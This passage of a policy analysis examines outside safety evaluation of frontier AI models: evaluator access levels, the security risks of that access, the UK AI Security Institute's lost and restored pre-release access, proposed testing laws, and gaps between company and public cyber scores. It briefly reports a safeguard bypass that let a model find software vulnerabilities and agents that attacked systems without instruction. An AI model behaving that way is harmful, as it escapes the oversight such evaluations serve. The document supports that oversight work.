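The model can change during a test. Brundage and colleagues, drawing partly on their own experience as evaluators, describe updates that invalidated earlier results and providers that switched to weaker or compressed versions without notice when their servers were overloaded. If the measured success rate falls from 40% on Monday to 31% on Thursday, the cause may be chance, a software bug or a different model, and the evaluator has few ways to find out which unless the company discloses it.

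### Time, tools and computing power

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators adequate access, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, no company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days as of January 2026.

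UK AISI's early plan for its own testing shows what a longer window buys. The AI Security Institute divided its work into three tiers:

- Light tests are automated. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and their accuracy is low.
- Standard tests take one to two weeks. Staff work by hand to draw out the model's abilities, develop new attacks and read individual successes and failures.
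- Elevated tests take several weeks. They include full red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and sometimes uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who don't.

An evaluator with less than a week can run the first tier and perhaps part of the second. That is enough time to find out whether the model does better than its predecessors on a fixed set of tasks, but not whether it would help a real person do something dangerous, because recruiting participants, running the study and analysing the results takes more than five days.

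Under this plan, a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. This uses limited staff efficiently, but it relies on the light tests to catch anything serious, and the institute listed as an open question whether they would produce false negatives. A tester who sees 6% where the true figure is 30% may never start the longer test that would have corrected the mistake.

An evaluator can report that it found no dangerous ability whether it searched thoroughly or ran out of time, so readers need to know how long it had.

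The company's limit on requests can further reduce how much testing fits in the window. Suppose an evaluator wants to run 200 tasks ten times each, with five different ways of prompting the model. At 60 runs an hour, those 10,000 runs would take about 167 hours, or a week of running day and night, and mistakes will add to that. Brundage and colleagues complain of "crushingly low rate limits", of bugs that appear only after hours of testing, and of very large models that respond so slowly that the connection times out.

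An agent's performance also depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and try again after an error. An evaluator that builds its own scaffolding can find out what a skilled outsider could get from the model, but it needs the company's scaffolding, or a good description of it, to find out whether the company's product is dangerous. If the evaluator and the company use different scaffolding, a gap between their scores may be due more to the software than to the model.

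### What the company tells the evaluator

Even with full access to a model, an evaluator can't answer some questions by examining it. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of information a company could share: what it trained the model on, how it set the model up for use, what its own tests found, and how its safeguards work.

A model may score poorly on virology because it struggles with biology or because the company removed virology papers from its training data. In the second case, the evaluator would want to give the model the missing papers and test it again. A model may also decline a task because of its system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. An evaluator that can read the prompt can distinguish a refusal caused by these instructions from a lack of ability.

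Internal test results let an evaluator check its findings against those of a team that had more time. A company can help with this check without handing over the results. In one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not verify the attestation, so it was weak evidence about the model. But it put OpenAI on record, and a false attestation would be harder to excuse than saying nothing.

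A description of the company's methods would be better because it would show how many times the company ran each test, how it prompted the model and how uncertain the scores were. With full transcripts, the evaluator could also look for the point where the model failed and judge whether a better prompt would have helped. Outsiders lacked this information in the dispute over Claude Opus 5's idle hours in a biology study.

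### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine these terms into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, the company's statements about its own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
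| AL2, grey-box | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, classifier responses | Adds detailed test methods and the settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3, white-box | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

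Even AL1, the lowest access level, lets an evaluator solve the refusal problem, read the model's reasoning and work for four weeks. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had far less time than that, which alone put them below AL1.

Charnock and colleagues believe that the three levels match three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation. They inferred current practice from public documents, so companies may have given some evaluators more access than the levels suggest. A company can also offer different levels for different kinds of access, for example grey-box access to the model with very little information about it.

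How far one kind of access can replace another matters most when a company is reluctant to give every kind. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period because they reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs. A company that doesn't want to share documents could allow deeper access to the model instead. But these substitutions have narrow limits. An evaluator with five days has no time to read a thousand pages of internal reports, and even the complete training data would not make a hidden backdoor easy to find from outputs alone.

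Brundage and colleagues add a category, "outside-the-box" access, that does not fit on the scale from black-box to white-box. It covers training data and details, source code, documentation, logs and organisational records, as well as helpful-only models and custom fine-tuning. The category is useful because an evaluator could have all of a model's weights and still not know which tests the company had run and left out, or what its staff had said about the results. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026, the deepest access they knew of was API testing, some non-public documents, chain of thought, one staff interview, helpful-only versions and private attestations. The embedded evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to admit would see far more, if the companies give them the employee-like access the term implies.

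### The case against deeper access

Companies have commercial reasons to limit outsiders' access, but some of their security concerns are genuine. The fullest account of these concerns is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators, not government regulators, but an intruder who stole a government tester's password could do much the same damage.

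Their Access–Risk Matrix sets kinds of access against kinds of harm. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, and a medium one that it makes the harm noticeably easier. This is a selection from the matrix:

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | Not applicable | Low | Medium |
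| Its internals, to read | High | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |
| Its internals, to change | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| The computers it runs on | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

Even plain queries carry some risk, because someone can collect a model's answers in bulk and train a copy on them, which is called distillation. Log-probabilities add to the risk, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and design. Read access to the weights is worse, since anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. A helpful-only version is dangerous even if nobody steals it, because an evaluator could ask it for help attacking a company's network.

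The number of people with access also matters. Under the agreements that CAISI signed in May 2026, evaluators from across the US government may take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, according to Digital Policy Alert. This brings in expertise that no AI company has, but it also gives an intruder more accounts to steal.

The clearest precedent is LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Meta had sent out the model itself, and a company that tests through an API doesn't do that. Of the incidents Hurel and colleagues describe, only this one began with a company giving its model to outside researchers. Others involved an employee accused of stealing trade secrets, criminals who adapted an open model, and customers who may have abused an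 ordinary API.

The evidence is thinnest for access that nobody revokes. An evaluator could finish its work and leave its account open, and somebody else could find the password months later. Hurel and colleagues give the example of an Anthropic contractor that carelessly left a folder of guidance on websites open to anyone. This did not involve an evaluator's forgotten account, and there is no evidence that anybody misused the folder. Hurel and colleagues also leave the risk blank for read access to a model's internals, although their text says lingering access amplifies the other threats at every level. An open account with read access to a model's weights seems at least as worrying as one that only allows queries.

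Hurel and colleagues call some of the threats hypothetical and the ratings indicative. Companies rarely disclose incidents, so a short list of cases does not prove that the risk is small. The matrix is more useful for matching protections to kinds of access than for deciding whether to grant access.

The two sides differ most on fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues place it in AL2, which they consider feasible today and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues treat it as a form of write access, which they rate as the most dangerous kind. The disagreement shrinks once it is clear where the altered model goes. If an evaluator could change the version that customers use, the high rating would be right. If the evaluator trains a separate copy that never leaves a sealed environment on the company's servers, as Hurel and colleagues recommend, it can't tamper with anyone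 else's model. The remaining risk is that a dangerous copy, or the method for making one, leaks.

### What the protections cost the evaluator

Most of the proposed protections come from other industries and would probably work, but many of them also make the test weaker.

Keeping the model on the company's servers prevents an evaluator from leaking the weights, and a suitable API can still allow some white-box methods. However, the evaluator then depends on the company for the speed of the connection and for assurance that the model has not changed.

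**Logging what evaluators do.** Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies and evaluators record and review sessions, which would help them notice a stolen account. But the logs may also show the company the test questions. Brundage and colleagues instead want environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the tests, so that it can't prepare its next model for them. They report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. For a public evaluator, the questions may also be secret because a good test of weapons knowledge can reveal what a government knows. CAISI's agreements support testing in classified settings, which is one way to protect such questions.

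**Secure enclaves** are protected areas of a computer chip where a test can run without either side seeing the other's secrets, so they could resolve the conflict over logging. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried them with software from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, but so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The method also requires all parties to be online at the same time and is still inefficient for very large computations. For now, an evaluator that insisted on an enclave could not test the models that matter most.

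Evaluators could work in a clean room, either at the company's offices or on its devices, as advisers do when they inspect a firm's books before a merger. They would see more documents, but they would have to travel and might have to work without their own tools, and the people they were assessing would watch them work.

A company can limit each evaluator's access to what its agreed task requires, or divide the work so that no single evaluator sees everything. This limits the damage from a stolen password, but it also prevents an evaluator from following up an unexpected finding. Someone with permission to test a model on chemistry who notices that it is behaving deceptively would need to negotiate new access, with perhaps three days left to test.

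Background checks, security reviews and confidentiality agreements delay the start of an evaluation, and can take up a significant part of a one-week testing window. The delay matters little if the parties complete them once for a series of models, so standing agreements such as those of UK AISI and CAISI have an advantage over a new contract for every release. A requirement to destroy data afterwards is a more serious problem, because the evaluator loses the transcripts it would need to defend a disputed result.

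The simplest remedy for forgotten accounts is a password that expires on a fixed date. But Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep stable access to the version they tested, even after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the test. A company could meet both demands by archiving the version and reopening access on request. If it doesn't, an evaluator whose result the company disputes can recheck it only on the public model, which has safeguards that the tested version did not.

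## Who decides whether a public evaluator may test

Helpful-only versions and longer testing windows are no use to an evaluator that never receives the model. In Britain and the United States, frontier companies give evaluators access to their models by agreement and can stop doing so. In September 2026, UK AISI did not get access to at least one important model, and the dispute that followed showed that a company's home government can also influence whether an evaluator gets access.

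### What the voluntary agreements commit each side to

The US agreements cover testing before a model's public release, assessments afterwards and related research, Axios reported when the Commerce Department announced the latest ones in May 2026. CAISI tests models that the companies provide, but the agreements are not legally binding, so a company can stop cooperating without breaking the law. It can also limit its cooperation by withholding some models, providing a model a week before launch instead of a month, or providing it only with its safeguards on.

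UK AISI's arrangements give companies much the same freedom. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents. Companies also do not have to act on the institute's findings. If the institute concludes that a model's safeguards are too weak and the company disagrees, the company can still release the model immediately.

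Companies agreed to pre-release testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Six months later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get access to unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons.

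In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, told The Times that the voluntary agreements would become mandatory and that he was confident President Trump would not object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. No such law followed, and in November 2026 the Business Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps.

On 8 July 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that UK AISI was already receiving the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment, so ministers could reasonably say that they had not needed a law. He defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Within two months of his statement, Anthropic had released a model that the institute had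 not seen.

### How UK AISI lost access and got it back

The US government had already shown how quickly it could cut off foreign users. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after Anthropic unveiled them. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software vulnerabilities and potentially exploit them. Anthropic said the ban forced it to take both models down for everybody, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The administration lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, but Mythos 5 returned only to US-based organisations the government had approved. UK AISI must have had its own arrangement, because eWEEK describes tests it ran on agents powered by Mythos 5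 in late July.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which also relayed a Financial Times report that similar US organisations did have access. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Anthropic did not explain the decision but hinted at a reason in its announcement, where it said that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

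The same model was released that day under the name Claude Fable 5.1, so UK AISI lacked only time before the launch and access to the version with looser safeguards.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap in a September letter to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Business Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

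That careful phrase doesn't guarantee that every important model will be included. It also offers limited reassurance here, because Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 5.5 could help develop new biological weapons rests largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. An evaluator that didn't test the older model is less able to check that assessment.

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An anonymous senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The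 official added that the developers were American companies and that the US government had applied the same policy to "every new frontier model".

The security argument is coherent. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help people repair or exploit them, so a government has reason to want to test it first. It is less clear why an allied tester had to wait, particularly if the model would stay on the company's servers during the test. The claim about "every new frontier model" also seems to conflict with UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before release, though both can be true if American testers finished early enough for UK AISI to test it before then.

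If so, the policy makes UK AISI wait until the American review is finished. Suppose a company finishes a model 30 days before launch. If the American review takes 20 days, UK AISI has ten days left to test, and a 30-day review would leave it no time before launch, even though nobody had refused it access.

How much of the story is established varies by model:

| Model | Release | Did UK AISI test it before release? | Basis |
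|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, US organisations only | No | De Zoete's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes | De Zoete's letter and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports, unconfirmed by Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Press reports, unconfirmed by OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September, selected users only | Testing under way by 12 October, before general release | Narayan's speech |

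The entries for Opus 5.5 and the two smaller GPT-6 models rely on ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which linked the White House request to the launches of 22 September. Neither company answered ITPro's questions. The request itself has better support, since Business Standard reported that a British official had confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg. On the record, the British government said only that the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and the companies.

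The request may also explain what happened to Mythos 5.1, but this is less certain. Politico wrote that Anthropic "appears" to have agreed to it. But Anthropic withheld the model more than three weeks before Politico's report, and it never said that Washington had asked it to. The company's public reference to coordinating with the government makes the connection likely but does not prove it.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had restored UK access after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it was 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

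Narayan confirmed the outcome the next day in a speech at Imperial College London. He said UK AISI was now evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He described weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, at the UN General Assembly in New York and at a gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying the purpose of the talks was "to retain access". The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

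Gemini 4 Argon is a slightly odd example, because it is Google's model and Politico's report named OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had also announced Argon on 30 September, with early access for the US government and a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The speech established that UK AISI had an important model before the general public did. It did not establish whether the institute had since received Mythos 5.1 or the models of 22 September, or whether it had received Argon as early as the US government.

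Narayan did not claim to have solved the underlying problem. Asked about access, he said that a country using technology from elsewhere had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express. Until September, people usually described UK AISI as dependent on the goodwill of companies. It also depends on the goodwill of the government where those companies are based, which no agreement between UK AISI and Anthropic can secure.

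### What happens when a company refuses

Laws and proposals differ most in what they do about a company that says no. The table includes two that are not in force.

| Route | Who tests | What the developer hands over | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK voluntary agreements | UK AISI | Models before release, as the company agrees | No legal consequence |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | US government agencies | Access to covered models for up to 30 days | No penalty under the order |
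| EU AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Information, and access to the model on demand | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The model, with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans | The developer would generally have to wait for the review and act on it |
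| UK AI Safety and Security Bill (a committee's proposal) | Independent verifiers | Evidence for its safety claims | A regulator could delay or prohibit deployment |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts whom the company admits | Employee-like access to models, systems, staff and documents | No legal consequence |

The American executive order asks agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most advanced models. According to MeriTalk, it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Associated Press describes up to 30 days of vetting before a model's public release, while MeriTalk describes up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners". The difference matters for Britain because, if MeriTalk's description is right, the administration had provided for an American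 head start in June, well before anyone reported a request about UK AISI.

The framework was still unfinished at the start of July, and in early August the White House was meeting Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to persuade them to submit models for testing. But calling this testing "voluntary" can be misleading. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had just cut Anthropic off from its foreign customers. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request. Neither measure punished a company for refusing a test, but any company considering a refusal would have been aware of them.

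Of the powers in the table, only the EU's already let a public body insist on testing a frontier model. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing. But the AI Office began in August with requests for information, and the law doesn't require it to test each model before launch. A new model can therefore reach European customers before any public evaluator in Europe has tested it.

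The EU body with the legal power has started with paperwork, while UK AISI has tested models before release for years without such power. This is the best evidence for the voluntary approach, but the comparison is uneven because UK AISI started almost three years earlier and the EU's enforcement powers are only months old.

The American AI Security Act would require the government testing that the executive order leaves voluntary. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, access to covered models before their first release and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers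 would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model. MeriTalk reports that a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill is before two House committees.

There is a case for giving the NSA the job, since it has classified knowledge and security-cleared staff that a private evaluator lacks. But the list of dangers is narrow. A review of what a model could help a hostile user do may miss harm the model causes without being told to. In the incidents that alarmed politicians in the summer of 2026, agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack.

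Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October under which NIST would set the standards, government and private evaluators would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check compliance. A committee aide suggested leaving weapons tests to people with national security expertise and giving private evaluators questions such as whether agents deceive their operators, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). This is a sensible division of labour, but the framework has no legislative text, and the aide said penalties would be negotiated later. Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill under which NIST's centre would have developed voluntary testing standards.

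Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Audits can hold a company to its commitments, but an auditor who only checks records does not separately measure what the model can do.

In Britain, the Business Committee proposed in November a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent verification of safety claims. The regulator could also pause high-risk training and suspend services whose risks the company can't control, according to the Society for Computers & Law. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

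The government has not adopted the plan. In a letter to Byrne in September, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". His October speech came with plans to improve cyber defences and examine how to report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. At the end of November, two months after the dispute, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks. For the time being he asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

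Embedded evaluators may see more than any public evaluator does now, but the company decides whom to admit, and a government has no automatic right to what they learn. A dispute over a METR report shows why that matters, whether or not the evaluators are embedded. In October 2026 METR published a redacted report on how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Byrne asked Anthropic for the full text, and on 4 December the company declined, saying the redacted passages contained commercially sensitive information that could speed up other developers' work.

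Anthropic's concern has merit as an argument against publication, because a detailed account of how to automate AI research would be useful to anyone trying to do it. But Byrne replied the same day that a parliamentary committee could read the report in confidence. His letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), gave the company until 11 December and recorded that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and had called the findings serious. Anthropic therefore accepted that the matter was serious while it decided which parts of the evidence elected politicians could see.

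### Whether governments should compel access

The simplest argument for compelling access is that under a voluntary system, a company can choose which models to share. If it shares nine of its ten models and withholds the one its own staff worry about, the evaluator has covered 90% of the models but perhaps very little of the danger. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to hide a bad result, and American organisations had access to it. But an evaluator in a voluntary system can't rule this out, because a company with something to hide can give the same answer as one with an innocent scheduling problem.

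A legal duty would also make access more predictable. An evaluator that knows it will receive every model above a certain level can hire staff and build tests months ahead. UK AISI instead relied on a minister negotiating at Dumfries House to regain the access it had in August.

Defenders of voluntary testing reply that a law might give the institute less access than it has now. Under the current arrangements, companies have given it classifier scores, known vulnerabilities and versions of their models without safeguards. A statute might require only "access to the model", which a company could satisfy with an ordinary connection. Staff who now speak freely to testers might become more guarded if the testers' findings could delay a launch. Narayan, who told Reuters in August that Britain's early access was "really, really unique", said the priority was public safety rather than "obsessing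 only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*.

This objection is serious but hard to test, because no country has yet moved from voluntary to compulsory testing of frontier models. Legislators could reduce the problem by specifying the access in detail, including helpful-only versions and a minimum number of days. The Business Committee's separate regulator is also meant to help, since UK AISI would remain a scientific body. But companies would know that UK AISI's evidence could reach the regulator, so they might be almost as guarded with the institute as with the regulator. Goodwill also did not protect the institute in September, when one request from the White House seems to have outweighed almost three years of cooperation.

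Delaying a release can also do harm. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1, so a 30-day review of the older model would still have been running when the newer one was ready. A month's wait means lost sales for the company. It can also leave other people less safe, because models that find software flaws help to repair them, and some flaws stay open longer without a better model. In two British government pilots, frontier AI helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, ANI reports. How much the delay affects safety depends on who would get the model first, and a government could let trusted defenders use it during the review.

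The hardest objection to answer is that governments may not have enough testers. Suppose five companies each submit a new or substantially modified model every 45 days. The government will have three or four reviews under way at any time if each takes 30 days, and six or seven if each takes 60. The American centre has about $10 million a year for all its work, an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider technical staff to be UK AISI's most critical asset and warn against overstretching them.

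The American bill's deadline makes the shortage more dangerous. If the NSA runs out of time, the company may deploy its model. This protects companies from a slow bureaucracy, but it also means that an understaffed agency approves models by default, and the public might assume that a model had passed a review that nobody finished. A legislature that wants compulsory testing would have to pay for it first, or limit it to the few models that are much more capable than earlier ones.

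Britain also faces a problem of jurisdiction. If Parliament had required Anthropic to lend Mythos 5.1 and the US government had forbidden it, the company would have had to break one country's rules or keep the model out of the British market. Anthropic already offered the model only to American organisations, so a duty limited to models offered in the UK would not have applied to it. Britain could threaten to exclude a company's other products, but it would then lose models that its own businesses and cyber defenders want. The European Union has more leverage because its market is larger, and the United States has more because the companies are based there.

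The case for compulsion is much stronger in Washington than in London, because a British law would help with a company's reluctance but not an American president's. Britain could still require publicity, which needs no extra testers or American consent. The government could publish each request that UK AISI makes for a model, with the date and the company's answer. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sought a modest version of this in 2024, when it requested the names of developers that had refused access. In September 2026, a published record would have shown whether the institute had asked for Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models and been turned down, which ministers never confirmed.

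## Measuring dangerous capabilities: public and company results compared

Companies and public evaluators have tested some of the same models for the same dangers, and their results can differ widely. In the system card for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, OpenAI reported that the model passed 93% of the company's simulated network attacks but completed UK AISI's simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. These figures can both be correct, because a score depends on how the tester set up the test as well as on the model.

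### How a test becomes a number

UK AISI has a suite of 96 narrow cyber tasks, each testing a particular skill. The usual format is capture the flag, in which the model has to retrieve text hidden in a vulnerable system. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of these tasks, at four levels of difficulty, to compare models over time. Only eight are at the expert level, which corresponds to at least ten years' experience, so a single task changes the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

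A real cyberattack combines many skills, so UK AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks whose weaknesses an attacker has to find and exploit in sequence. The best known, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a fictional company with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, such as scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones so that a model gets credit for partial progress.

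The evaluator then decides how much help and how many tokens to give the model. UK AISI provides standard hacking tools and simple scaffolding, and allows 100 million tokens for an attempt at a range and either 50 million or 2.5 million for a narrow task. The 2.5 million limit keeps new scores comparable with old ones, but UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what recent models can do. Even the 100 million limit stopped the best models while they were still improving.

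Companies' scores also depend on how much effort goes into the testing. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview reproduced 83% of the known software flaws in a public benchmark called CyberGym, against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later reported 74% for Opus 4.6, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On those figures, Mythos Preview's lead shrank from 16 points to nine, although Opus 4.6 itself had not changed.

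Models don't do the same thing every time, so testers run each task repeatedly. They can then report either the average success rate per attempt or the share of tasks that the model solves at least once. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 10% of the time therefore has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, found that GPT-5.5 solved seven of 11 long attack scenarios, or 64%, but its average success rate was 26%.

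The better rule depends on the attacker. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed needs only one success, while one whose first failure sets off an alarm needs a high success rate per attempt.

Interpreting a score also requires a baseline. UK AISI gave its questions to people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models have since far surpassed the biology score, although answering questions is easier than helping somebody in a laboratory.

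UK AISI measures the length of cyber tasks by the time human experts need to complete them. It has timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each.

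In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, but it is unclear by how much. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit, so the suite's tasks were too short to show where the model begins to fail.

### The same models in company and public tests

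The table sets the companies' cyber results for two models beside UK AISI's.

| Model and ability | Company's own result | UK AISI's result | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, single hacking tasks | 100% on 35 public challenges | 73% on expert-level tasks | The public challenges had become too easy |
| Mythos Preview, harder attacks | 83% of known flaws reproduced at the first attempt | The Last Ones completed in 3 of 10 attempts, later 6 of 10 with a newer checkpoint | Anthropic measured one skill, UK AISI a whole attack |
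| GPT-5.5, single hacking tasks | At the top of its professional-level test | 67% per attempt on expert-level tasks, 90% with five attempts | Different tasks, and OpenAI allowed 12 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, network attacks | 14 of 15 scenarios passed | The Last Ones completed in 1 of 10 attempts, later given as 3 of 10 | OpenAI counted one success in 16 attempts as a pass |
| GPT-5.5, well-defended software | No complete working attack | Not part of these tests | UK AISI's ranges had no active defenders |

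OpenAI's 93% and UK AISI's 10% come from very different tests. Some of OpenAI's 15 scenarios involve only basic movement between machines using valid accounts, and one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. Under that rule, a model that completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts would probably have passed it.

The companies and UK AISI agree that capabilities are increasing. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its most cyber-capable model, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it a step up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps across its ten attempts, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It didn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part, the failure is little evidence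 of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

Some of the agreement between the public and company results probably comes from counting the same test twice. Anthropic's card also describes an outside test in which Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network but failed on an industrial one. This closely matches UK AISI's account, though the passage doesn't name the tester and gives the expert's time as "over 10 hours", where UK AISI estimates 20. It also omits the number of attempts, so readers don't learn that the model failed to complete the company network attack in seven out of ten.

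GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones is harder to reconcile. OpenAI's card says UK AISI found one success in ten attempts, while UK AISI's May post reports three in ten and doesn't explain the change. UK AISI may have run the test again or received a different version of the model. Chance could also explain a difference this small between two sets of ten attempts.

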